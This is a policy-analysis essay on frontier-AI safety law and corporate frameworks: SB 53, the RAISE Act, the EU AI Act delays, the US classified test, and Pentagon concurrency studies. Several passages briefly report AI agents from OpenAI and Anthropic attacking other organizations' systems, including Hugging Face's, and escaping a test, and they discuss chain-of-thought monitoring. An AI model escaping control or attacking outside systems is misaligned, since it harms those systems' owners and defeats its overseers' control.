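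New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shares much of its text with California's law. *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced an earlier version of the act and brought it closer to the California law. The bill also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

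| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Changes to a framework | Publish them with a justification within 30 days | The same |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
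| Keeping the law current | A state department recommends new definitions every year | A new state office can make rules |

New York is already preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated unit on November 17 and that the new state office had opened registration for large developers.

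Neither law does much to hold a company to its framework. A developer whose framework requires something that has become very expensive can pay for it, break the rule and risk a fine, or amend the framework. SB 53 doesn't say how to count violations, so a long breach might bring one fine or many, but the amounts are small. If a pause idled $25 million worth of computing a week (an invented figure), one week would cost as much as 25 maximum fines in California. Amending the framework is cheaper still. The company has to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, so it could work under a weaker rule for a month before the public finds out.

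Anthropic supported SB 53 and wrote shortly before it took effect that the law ensures companies can't quietly abandon their commitments later. The word "quietly" is accurate, because a company can still abandon a commitment openly if it explains why.

The laws fix the form of a safety policy more firmly than its content. California's legislators noted that frameworks were already an industry practice among the major developers, and they built the law around them. Karnofsky thinks regulation usually works this way at present, because lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. The structure of a few voluntary documents from 2023 has therefore become part of state law. Even if capability thresholds prove a poor way to manage risk, large developers will have to explain how they define and assess them until the Legislature changes the statute. The burden is light today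 because companies can largely decide what to say about each required subject.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May 2026, would add to developers' obligations by requiring the state to adopt minimum standards for their frameworks by July 2028. Illinois has also enacted its own law on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a conservative think tank. Each additional state that adopts a requirement helps it survive repeal elsewhere, but if three states copy the same mistake, all three legislatures have to correct it. Anthropic wants a single federal law and has asked that it avoid locking in particular technical approaches.

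### Why OpenAI and Anthropic keep two documents

Once a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company has good reason to promise only what it is sure it can do. That is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic keep their legal compliance documents separate from their more ambitious policies. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers its duties under SB 53 and other laws, while its Responsible Scaling Policy describes what the company thinks best practice should be. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework meets "baseline legal requirements" and its Preparedness Framework may go further.

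The differences between OpenAI's two documents are larger than that division suggests.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Manipulation of the public | Not tracked since 2025 | Covered, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |
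| Highest level in biology | Critical | Tier 3, with nearly the same definition |
| Consequence of the highest level | Safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release | No special rule; OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |

The legal document is broader because legislators set a much lower bar for catastrophe and the EU's code of practice covers manipulation. The voluntary document is stricter about what OpenAI must do with its most dangerous models during development. After the Hugging Face attack, that stage arguably matters most, but OpenAI left its strongest promise about it out of the document that California can most clearly enforce.

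A reasonable defense of this arrangement is that a separate voluntary policy lets OpenAI state goals it might miss. If every sentence in the Preparedness Framework exposed the company to a fine, its lawyers would probably remove the ambitious ones, and the public would end up with a single cautious document.

The voluntary policies are still partly subject to the law. A developer that claimed to be following one when it wasn't could be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 also defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. A prosecutor could argue that this definition covers the voluntary policies too, although both companies have clearly named another document as their framework.

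### The argument over binding commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic decided to stop implying that it would pause alone, which set off a long dispute about the purpose of safety promises. Karnofsky, who had advocated the change for a year, thinks every rigid commitment relies on a forecast that may be wrong. In his view, a commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it foresaw the situation correctly, but harder to do the right thing if it was mistaken.

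Karnofsky's evidence is the old policy's effect on Anthropic's work. He believes the company's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without it, because it gave people in many departments, who had other priorities, a shared goal that leaders had publicly announced. The results for security were mixed. The policy concentrated effort on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems, and Karnofsky worries that duller but more widely useful security work suffered.

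Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy did more harm than good for the next safety level. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the model weights from state-backed hackers in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something with much the same effect. Staff could attempt long shots, or make ordinary small improvements and hope that the deadline came late. Karnofsky also felt pressure not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, and he wanted to remove that pressure, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

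From this he concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running a 5K, where he would get a better time by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

Critics replied on the forum LessWrong, where Karnofsky also published his case. One commenter argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. On this view, a pause always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, not on a test result.

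Karnofsky answered that the revision had been long and difficult, so "anytime" was unfair. He also said that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that he had written in favor of escape clauses from the start. Both points are true, but they don't fully answer the objection, because the company still finished revising its promise before it had to give up much to keep it.

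Earlier statements by other Anthropic employees made the dispute more bitter. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

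Several critics said people had made career decisions based on the old promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen.

Habryka considers Anthropic's old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to drop it, but still wants Anthropic to face consequences for breaking its word. Zvi largely agrees. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but expects the change to make other companies and governments less willing to rely on such promises.

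Karnofsky makes a strong case that Anthropic's old commitment was badly designed, but a company's next promise is credible only if it faced consequences for breaking the last one. The commitment shaped Anthropic's behavior while its demands were moderate, but the company dropped it before reaching the threshold at which those demands would have become severe.

### Why less lock-in can mean more churn

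The two sides disagree about how much of a burden it is for a company to revise its own policy. Let f be that burden, counting staff time, embarrassment and lost trust. The company makes a change if it would gain more than f. The table applies two values of f to four invented proposals.

| Proposed change | Company's gain | Effect on safety | If f is $10 million | If f is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
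| Remove a test that measures nothing useful | $40 million | Better | Changed | Kept |
| Drop an expensive safeguard that works | $60 million | Worse | Changed | Kept |
| Replace a threshold that no longer makes sense | $150 million | Better | Changed | Changed |
| Withdraw a promise to pause | $500 million | Worse | Changed | Changed |

When revision is cheap, the company makes all four changes, and nobody can rely on its policy for long. If revision costs $100 million, the company keeps the working safeguard but also the useless test, and it still drops the promise to pause. Revision would have to cost more than $500 million to protect that promise, and the company would then be stuck with the senseless threshold as well.

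The Pentagon has both problems. GAO criticizes it for fixing requirements too early, yet the list of capabilities in the F-35's Block 4 upgrade kept changing. Making requirements easier to change would help with the first problem but could easily make the second worse.

The trade-off is less severe if f is higher for harmful changes than for helpful ones. SB 53's requirement to publish a justification helps slightly, because a company can justify removing a useless test more easily than dropping a safeguard that works. But the requirement covers only the framework a company publishes under the law. Anthropic's promise to pause was in its voluntary policy, and the company explained at length why it withdrew the promise, though no law required it to.

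## Laws that apply before their technical standards exist

California's SB 53 makes large developers write their own frameworks and then follow them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets the duties itself but leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. Some of those duties took effect before the detail existed.

The Act treats software that ranks job applicants, for example, as high-risk, meaning that it could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Its supplier must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act doesn't say what level is appropriate or how to measure it. Legislators often leave such questions to engineers, who know more about them and can revise a standard more easily than a parliament can revise a law.

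In the EU, harmonised standards connect the law to engineering. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained to the European Ombudsman that it asks a recognised standards body to write a standard, reviews the result and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. A supplier that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

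### What a company does without a standard

A supplier can comply with the Act without using a harmonised standard, but must then decide for itself what "appropriate" means and defend that choice to a regulator who may disagree. It can work from a draft standard and redo the work if the final version differs, or keep the product off the market until the rules are clearer.

For some systems, the lack of a standard also rules out self-assessment, the cheapest procedure. A supplier of remote face recognition may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards. If none exist, it must hire an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Many EU countries were late setting up the arrangements for approving these assessors, so a supplier might have needed a certificate before anyone in its country could issue one.

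### Missed dates and the Digital Omnibus

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that in May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the Act's technical standards by April 2025. Legislators were still negotiating the Act in 2023, so the two bodies began work on requirements that could still change. They missed the April deadline and then an extended one in August 2025.

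The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed in November 2025, would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the standards. The rules would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that companies had enough technical support, with fixed final dates in case the confirmation came too late. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept only the fixed dates. Companies can plan around these more easily, but legislators will face the same problem in 2027 if the standards are late again.

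The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

| Duty | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for breaking those rules | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, for systems already on the market |
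| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| General-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus changed some of the duties as well as the dates. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, which is part of the test for whether a system is high-risk, and moved most of the requirements for AI in machinery to a separate machinery law. A manufacturer that spent 2025 preparing a machine for the AI Act now has to wait for new machinery rules, due by August 2028. Companies that had prepared early were the most exposed to this requirements churn.

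CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard gained legal effect on October 14, ten weeks after the original high-risk deadline. It covers quality management, or how a company organizes and checks its work. The presumption extends only to the requirements a standard covers, so the supplier of hiring software can now show that it has a proper quality system, but it still has no harmonised standard for accuracy. The other standards were still in development in October.

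In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) also raised the problem of transparency. If standards bodies decide what "appropriate" means, their choices affect job applicants and patients, and the Ombudsman wants the public to see more of how those choices are made.

### Estimates of the compliance cost

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system comply, and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

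Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, gives a higher range for certain systems, €23,850 to €40,400 each, and attributes it to the Commission. This range needs some caution because Mills writes for a small trade site. But all these estimates are weak because nobody can price a requirement accurately before the standard specifies what it involves.

### What the delay saved and what it cost

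Companies had good reasons to want more time. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks, which may use high-risk AI to judge whether a customer can repay a loan, were relieved by the delay. A bank that built its controls in early 2026 might have had to rebuild them once the standards appeared.

A rough calculation puts a value on avoiding that. Let compliance cost €32,000 per system, about the middle of Mills's range, and assume an even chance that the final standard forces the supplier to redo half of the work. The expected waste is

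0.5 × 0.5 × €32,000 = €8,000

That is €500 a month for each system over the 16-month delay. If the rules would have prevented more than €500 of harm per system each month, the delay cost society more than it saved in rework. A system that wrongly rejects a few qualified applicants a month could easily do that much harm, though early compliance without a standard might not have prevented all of it.

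The delay also saved companies less than it seems to have, because it became law so late, and those that had not prepared gained the most. A careful company could not rely on a proposal that Parliament and the Council might reject, so it had probably done much of the work by July 2026.

However, the delay can leave a system outside the rules long after December 2027. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin to apply, until their designs change significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that one unit sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs don't change, but systems for private employers and banks have no such deadline.

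In a hypothetical example, suppliers introduce ten new hiring products a month and sell each one unchanged for five years. The 16-month delay adds 160 exempt products. If they all had to comply in December 2027, they would spend a combined 1,360 months on the market without the rules. With the exemption, the total is 9,600 months, about seven times as much.

The real multiple is probably lower because suppliers update AI products often, and a significant update ends the exemption. But the exemption gives suppliers a reason to put off redesigns, even ones that would make a product fairer or more accurate.

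*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes the Omnibus from the other direction, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". If that is right, companies will eventually pay to meet the same excessive requirements. The delay was easiest to justify where no assessor could yet issue a certificate, but it also added another 16 months of products to an exemption with no final date, which was much harder to justify.

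### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The EU began regulating the developers of general-purpose AI models before technical standards were ready. Since August 2, 2025, the AI Act has required them to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

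According to the European Parliament timeline, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models as of October 2026. It relies instead on a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Act called for the code by May 2, 2025, but the experts finished it on July 10. The Commission declared it adequate on August 1, the day before the duties began.

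Three weeks is very little time to build a safety program, but leading developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had safety frameworks, which the code calls for. All three signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

A signatory can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but the code doesn't give it the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. For the first year that the duties applied, until August 2, 2026, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models, so mistakes were less expensive. This was better than postponing the duties until standards existed, because the EU still hasn't requested those standards. Several generations of frontier models came out during that year, and the duties would not have applied to any of them.

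### A legal retrofit period

General-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, so the law in effect gives them a retrofit period.

| Model | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Released in May 2025 and still on the market in August 2027 | By August 2, 2027 |
| Released in May 2025 and withdrawn in early 2027 | Never |
| Released in September 2025 as a replacement | From its release, with fines possible from August 2026 |

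Many developers will never carry out the retrofit. A company that releases a stronger model every 12 weeks will release eight in two years, and may well retire the old model before the deadline. As with the oldest F-35s, paying to modify a model that is about to be retired makes little sense.

For models still on the market, the work is mostly paperwork. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers do not have to retrain an old model if that is impossible or if recovering the records would be disproportionately hard, but they must disclose and explain the gaps. This concession is sensible because old models add little danger once stronger ones are available.

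Developers may disagree with the Commission over what counts as a new model. Its guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as the same model. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2025, three days after the cut-off. If it came from the same pretraining run as Opus 4, released in May, Anthropic could argue that both have until 2027 to comply. A developer that kept improving an old base model could use the same argument for much longer, although the leading companies now use newer ones.

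### The first enforcement dispute

The Commission had been able to fine model developers for little more than two months when Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The case concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that attacked other organizations' systems, including Hugging Face's. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that on December 6 the Commission was still studying the companies' answers to its questions. Formal investigations could begin that month.

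Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. A hypothetical company with sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

The Act may not apply to these incidents, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about its reach. The Act excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they escaped. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, shortly before the Commission gained its power to fine. If the companies successfully argue that the research exclusion applies, the Act would not cover the stage at which their agents did the most visible damage, and no technical standard could correct that.

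### The classified American test

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The test sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

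Under that framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft in May had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days should be enough for automated hacking tests, but not for an eight-week study of people using the model. Ninety days would have been enough for both, but would have meant holding a model back for about as long as some companies take to produce the next one.

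According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the agencies met their August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contains or when companies would start using it. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

Secrecy makes sense because a published hacking test could help attackers and would let developers train their models to do well on it. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. Developers who can't see the threshold also can't plan their safeguards or release dates around it. European companies lack the standards that would make their legal obligations precise, but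 they at least know what the law requires of them.

The government also restricted models before it had finished its process for deciding which ones were dangerous enough to be covered. The Center for American Progress reports that in June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to remove them from public access. Officials completed the process more than a month later. By June 26, OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public.

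Both organizations describe the result as licensing in all but name. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* cites a clause stating that nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The order can authorize no licensing and still have that effect, because the administration used a separate power, export controls, to restrict Fable. A developer may therefore treat the voluntary test as compulsory if it thinks the government could otherwise take its model off the market.

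### Standards work at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and standards, has worked on AI for longer. It published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks in January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release. It issued a draft guide to reducing the misuse of powerful models in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began an initiative on standards for AI agents, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

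CAISI also tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. CIO Dive reports that NIST announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, then took the announcement down. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the classified assessments may build on CAISI's evaluations, which cover biological and chemical risks as well as hacking.

Following NIST's guidance doesn't give a developer a presumption of conformity, because there is no general federal duty to meet. The guidance matters more under state law, because SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, although few of these standards deal specifically with frontier models.

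## Whether the overlap is worth its cost

The EU applied its duties for general-purpose models before the technical standards existed, and waiting would probably have been worse. Some weapons programs have also benefited from overlapping development and production. In the 1960s the Pentagon approved production of the Pershing I missile more than two years before field testing began. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, reports that the program still met its most important goals without large cost increases or delays.

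Overlap worked for Pershing and failed for the F-35, but finding out whether it usually works requires comparing many programs.

### Cost growth across many programs

Glass compared 14 weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s and later reached the troops. Glass measured concurrency as the share of initial operational testing time that the Pentagon planned to schedule after approving production. The share was zero for the F/A-18 fighter and 100 percent for the Harpoon missile. To measure cost growth, Glass compared the latest estimate of unit cost with the original one, excluding the effects of inflation and changes in the number ordered.

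| Concurrency | Programs | Average share of testing after production approval | Average unit cost, compared with the original estimate | Average delay, compared with the planned schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 79% | 288% | 50% |
| Medium | 5 | 45% | 233% | 71% |
| Low | 5 | 15% | 193% | 59% |

Costs grew more in the more concurrent groups, but individual programs varied so much that the correlation was only 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Concurrency accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in cost growth. Its correlation with delay was too close to zero to matter. Glass gives it as 0.12, but the figures in the study's table yield −0.12, which would mean that the more concurrent programs slipped slightly less.

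People correctly remember this study as finding no strong link, which is a weaker result than finding no link. With only 14 programs, the true correlation between concurrency and cost growth could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.75. Correlation also measures how closely the programs follow a line, not how steep the line is. The best-fitting line through Glass's data rises from 170 percent of the original cost for a program with no concurrency to 315 percent for a fully concurrent one. That would be a very large effect if real, but 14 programs are too few to tell whether it is.

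Glass also cites a 1977 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense. The board looked at 62 programs from 1940 onward and found no correlation between concurrency and whether a program met its cost, schedule or performance goals. It didn't publish detailed data, so Glass couldn't check the result.

Birchler, Christle and Groo (2011), in *Cost Implications of Design/Build Concurrency*, revisited the question using newer programs and a different measure. They did the study for the Navy's acquisition office, which had blamed concurrency for much of the cost growth of the Littoral Combat Ship. They started with 43 mature programs but could make fair comparisons for only 28, including the F-22 fighter and the Virginia-class submarine. They measured concurrency as the share of development money that Congress authorized in the same years as production money, ignoring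 the last 5 percent of development spending.

The researchers' data did not support officials' suggestion that a moderate overlap would be best because too little drags a program out and too much is risky. Planned overlap explained about 14 percent of the variation in production cost growth, but only 2 percent once the researchers removed one extreme program, and actual overlap explained none of it.

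One result stood out. Excluding the extreme program, costs grew by an average of about 110 percent where planned overlap was below 30 percent, and by about 50 percent where it was higher. More overlap may have limited cost growth, in which case many managers should overlap more. Or managers may choose the least overlap for the programs they expect to be hardest, which would have had large overruns anyway. The study can't separate the two explanations.

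Both studies also compare each program with its own plan. Suppose a weapon would take ten years to develop sequentially, and managers plan to do it in seven by overlapping. If they finish 30 percent late, development takes 9.1 years. The records show a serious delay, although the weapon arrived almost a year sooner than it would have without the overlap. Glass recognized this problem, but the Pentagon had not prepared sequential plans for comparison.

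### How audits and statistics can both mislead

GAO's detailed audits tend to concern programs in trouble, which may make concurrency look more dangerous than it is. Glass found that nearly every major program of the period had at least some concurrency, and classed 13 of 31 as highly concurrent. An auditor who investigates a failing program will therefore nearly always find concurrency. If 90 out of 100 programs are concurrent, and a tenth of programs go badly wrong whether or not they are concurrent, nine of the ten that go wrong will be concurrent even though concurrency caused none of the failures.

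GAO's annual assessment has less of this problem because GAO chooses the 104 programs it covers partly by cost, so a program doesn't have to be failing to be included. Those programs are still unusually expensive, and probably unusually ambitious.

The statistical studies have the opposite weakness, since they leave out some of the worst failures. The Army began producing an anti-aircraft gun called DIVAD well before testing was complete. Tests then raised doubts about how well it worked, especially at long range, and the program ended in August 1985 after the Army had bought 146 guns. Glass's sample included only weapons that the military deployed, so DIVAD could not appear in it. Birchler and his colleagues likewise studied only programs that had reached first operational use, so they left out the F-35.

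Audits are still good evidence of how overlap causes damage. When engineers find a crack in a design and mechanics then have to strengthen aircraft already delivered, overlap has clearly caused the repair bill, regardless of how the auditor chose the program. But an audit of one program can't show how often this happens.

Overlap can also lead to very large losses in some programs even if its average link to cost is weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overlap saves $100 million when the design is mature and costs an extra $1.5 billion when it isn't. If 15 of every 16 overlapping programs have mature designs, the savings and losses cancel out. A statistician who ignored maturity would then find that overlap has no average effect on cost, even though one program in 16 loses $1.5 billion.

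Similarly, Birchler and colleagues thought that concurrency probably raises costs in particular circumstances, though they couldn't say which. GAO's work suggests that immature technology is one of them. In July 2026 GAO reported that some programs had entered a rapid acquisition pathway with technology that still needed time to develop, and that this had slowed delivery.

### Overlap at leading companies

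GAO's advice now puts more weight on speed. Slides in *Leading Practices* (2024) contrast GAO's traditional criteria, which focused on gaining knowledge before moving ahead, with newer ones that focus on getting products to market quickly.

The newer criteria draw on GAO's *Leading Practices* (2023), a study of 14 companies including SpaceX, Nvidia and Volvo. These companies design, test and produce in overlapping cycles. They aim first for a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that customers would find valuable, and postpone or drop features that would delay it. Danfoss, which makes industrial equipment, told GAO that it cut its average development time from more than 35 months in 2017 to less than 20 in 2021.

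This sounds like the concurrency that GAO criticizes, but the companies overlap different work.

| | Concurrency that GAO criticizes | Cycles at leading companies |
|---|---|---|
| What overlaps | Testing a design and producing it in quantity | Designing, simulating and testing prototypes |
| What a late discovery affects | The production line and every delivered unit | A prototype or a computer model |
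| When spending rises | Before tests confirm the design | As tests confirm the design |
| What happens to a late feature | It delays the product or becomes a retrofit | It waits for the next version |

One company, for example, overloaded a simulated industrial motor drive until it exploded. Its developers found the weak point and fixed it in the simulation, so N in the retrofit formula was zero. Even after production begins, companies can add improvements through software.

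The Pentagon has sometimes used the vocabulary without following the method. F-35 officials described the first aircraft with the TR-3 upgrade as a form of minimum viable product because pilots could train in it. GAO disagreed because the services needed aircraft that could fight and had to pay most of the full price without getting that capability. The Army built nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets in two versions that didn't meet soldiers' needs. GAO reported in June 2026 that the headsets are going into storage, though the Army may use some for testing.

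GAO's evidence for iterative development also has a selection problem. GAO chose the 14 companies partly for their high rankings and records of financial success, so a company that used the same methods and went bankrupt would not be in the study. The interviews show that rapid cycles can work, and how, but not how much they contributed to the companies' success.

A frontier model is partly like a prototype, because its developer can change it quickly for everyone, at least while it stays on the developer's servers. But a motor drive that explodes in a simulation can't hurt anyone, whereas a model with millions of users can do a lot of damage before the developer changes it.

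### Learning from gradual release

The best argument for releasing a model before its safety requirements are complete is that nobody can write good requirements without seeing the model in use. Real users try things that testers don't think of. A developer that releases a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, can find problems while they are still fairly small and use what it learns to write rules for the next model. Anthropic, for example, improved its safeguards after finding criminals and spies among its users.

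In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that concrete progress on making models safe has generally been closely tied to progress in their abilities. For example, developers couldn't have monitored a model's chain of thought before they had models that reasoned in writing. A committee that tried to write a complete safety standard in 2020 would have left out chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the main safeguards of 2026.

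However, this example supports building models more than selling them, because the most important lesson came from inside the laboratory. Pachocki says that OpenAI understood the potential of such monitoring while developing reasoning models. By the time it released o1-preview, its first reasoning product, it had already decided to hide the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to train the model to have acceptable-looking thoughts.

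Where developers do need real users, they may learn nearly as much from a small release as from a large one. Suppose a problem affects one user in 10,000. A trial with 100,000 people will almost certainly reveal it, since about ten cases would be expected. Releasing the model to 100 million people would produce about 10,000 cases, but the developer would learn little more about whether the problem exists. If a problem affects one user in 10 million, the trial has only about a 1 percent chance of finding a case. The full release would probably find it, but if the problem is a person building a biological weapon, the developer might find out only after people had been harmed.

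*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyzes a similar choice for companies when AI is improving quickly and adoption is hard to reverse. They can deploy now, run a limited pilot, or wait. In the paper's model, piloting first and committing late is sometimes best, provided the company learns enough from the pilot. Greater uncertainty makes waiting and piloting more attractive, but it doesn't change the value of deploying immediately if the payoff from doing so is proportional to how good the technology turns out to be.

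The less a developer knows about a model's dangers, the more it stands to gain from finding out before a full release. If a launch is equally likely to gain $100 million or lose $60 million, launching now is worth $20 million on average. If the stakes rise to a gain of $200 million or a loss of $160 million, the average is still $20 million. But a company that can first find out which outcome to expect will launch only in the good case, so it gains an average of $50 million with the smaller stakes and $100 million with the larger ones, before subtracting the cost of the delay.

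Outsiders also benefit little from what a developer learns if the developer keeps it private. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that the laboratories best placed to learn about a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully. A developer might fix a problem without reporting it, or decide that it isn't serious and carry on.

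### Standards written too early

Rules written early can be bad. Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin that nobody could measure, and GAO blames some of the Pentagon's worst programs on requirements that managers set before they understood the technology. An AI law that had set its technical details in 2022 might now require companies to run useless tests. Waiting until people understand the technology avoids wasting money on such rules and taking false comfort from passing the wrong test.

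But waiting has consequences too, because customers and engineers build on whatever the developer does in the meantime. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) looks at the history of the internet, consumer products and energy, and observes that governments must often make policy under uncertainty. It recommends supplementing real-world experience with other kinds of evidence, so that governments can address emerging risks as well as those that have already caused harm.

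Some requirements also need much less technical knowledge than others. A company can decide to log what its models do and keep test agents off the open internet without knowing what they will attempt, whereas nobody can say in advance exactly which biology questions a future model should refuse. OpenAI could have written most of its August 2026 rules on isolation and monitoring before its agents attacked Hugging Face. It would have had to revise the details, but it delayed more because it underestimated the models than because it lacked technical knowledge.

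The mathematical model in *Robust Technology Regulation* gives another reason to set some limits early. If a regulator doesn't know how a developer will learn about the risks, there is no limit to how badly rules without a hard quota can perform in the worst case. A quota can limit harm even if nobody yet knows how the technology will cause it. But the quota can still be far too low, so this is a better argument for early limits on the most dangerous uses of AI than for detailed rules about everything.

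### Handing the lead to a rival

If one developer waits, customers may use another company's model instead, and the wait will have achieved nothing. It could make things worse if the rival is less careful. This is the reasoning behind the clauses about rivals in the companies' frameworks.

How much truth there is in it depends on two numbers. Let a be the share of the delayed model's use that moves to a rival, and k the harm that the rival's model does per use, compared with the delayed one. The delay reduces harm if

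a × k < 1

| Share of use that moves to the rival | Rival's harm per use | Harm compared with no delay |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | The same | 40% |
| 60% | 1.5 times as much | 90% |
| 80% | Twice as much | 160% |

These figures are invented, but they show that a delay can still reduce harm when most customers switch to a somewhat more harmful product. A delay increases harm when a × k is above 1. If only 40 percent of the use moves, but the rival's model does three times as much harm per use, a × k is 1.2. The formula leaves out longer-term effects, which could go either way. A careful developer that falls behind may lose influence over how others build AI, or it may give its rivals less reason to rush.

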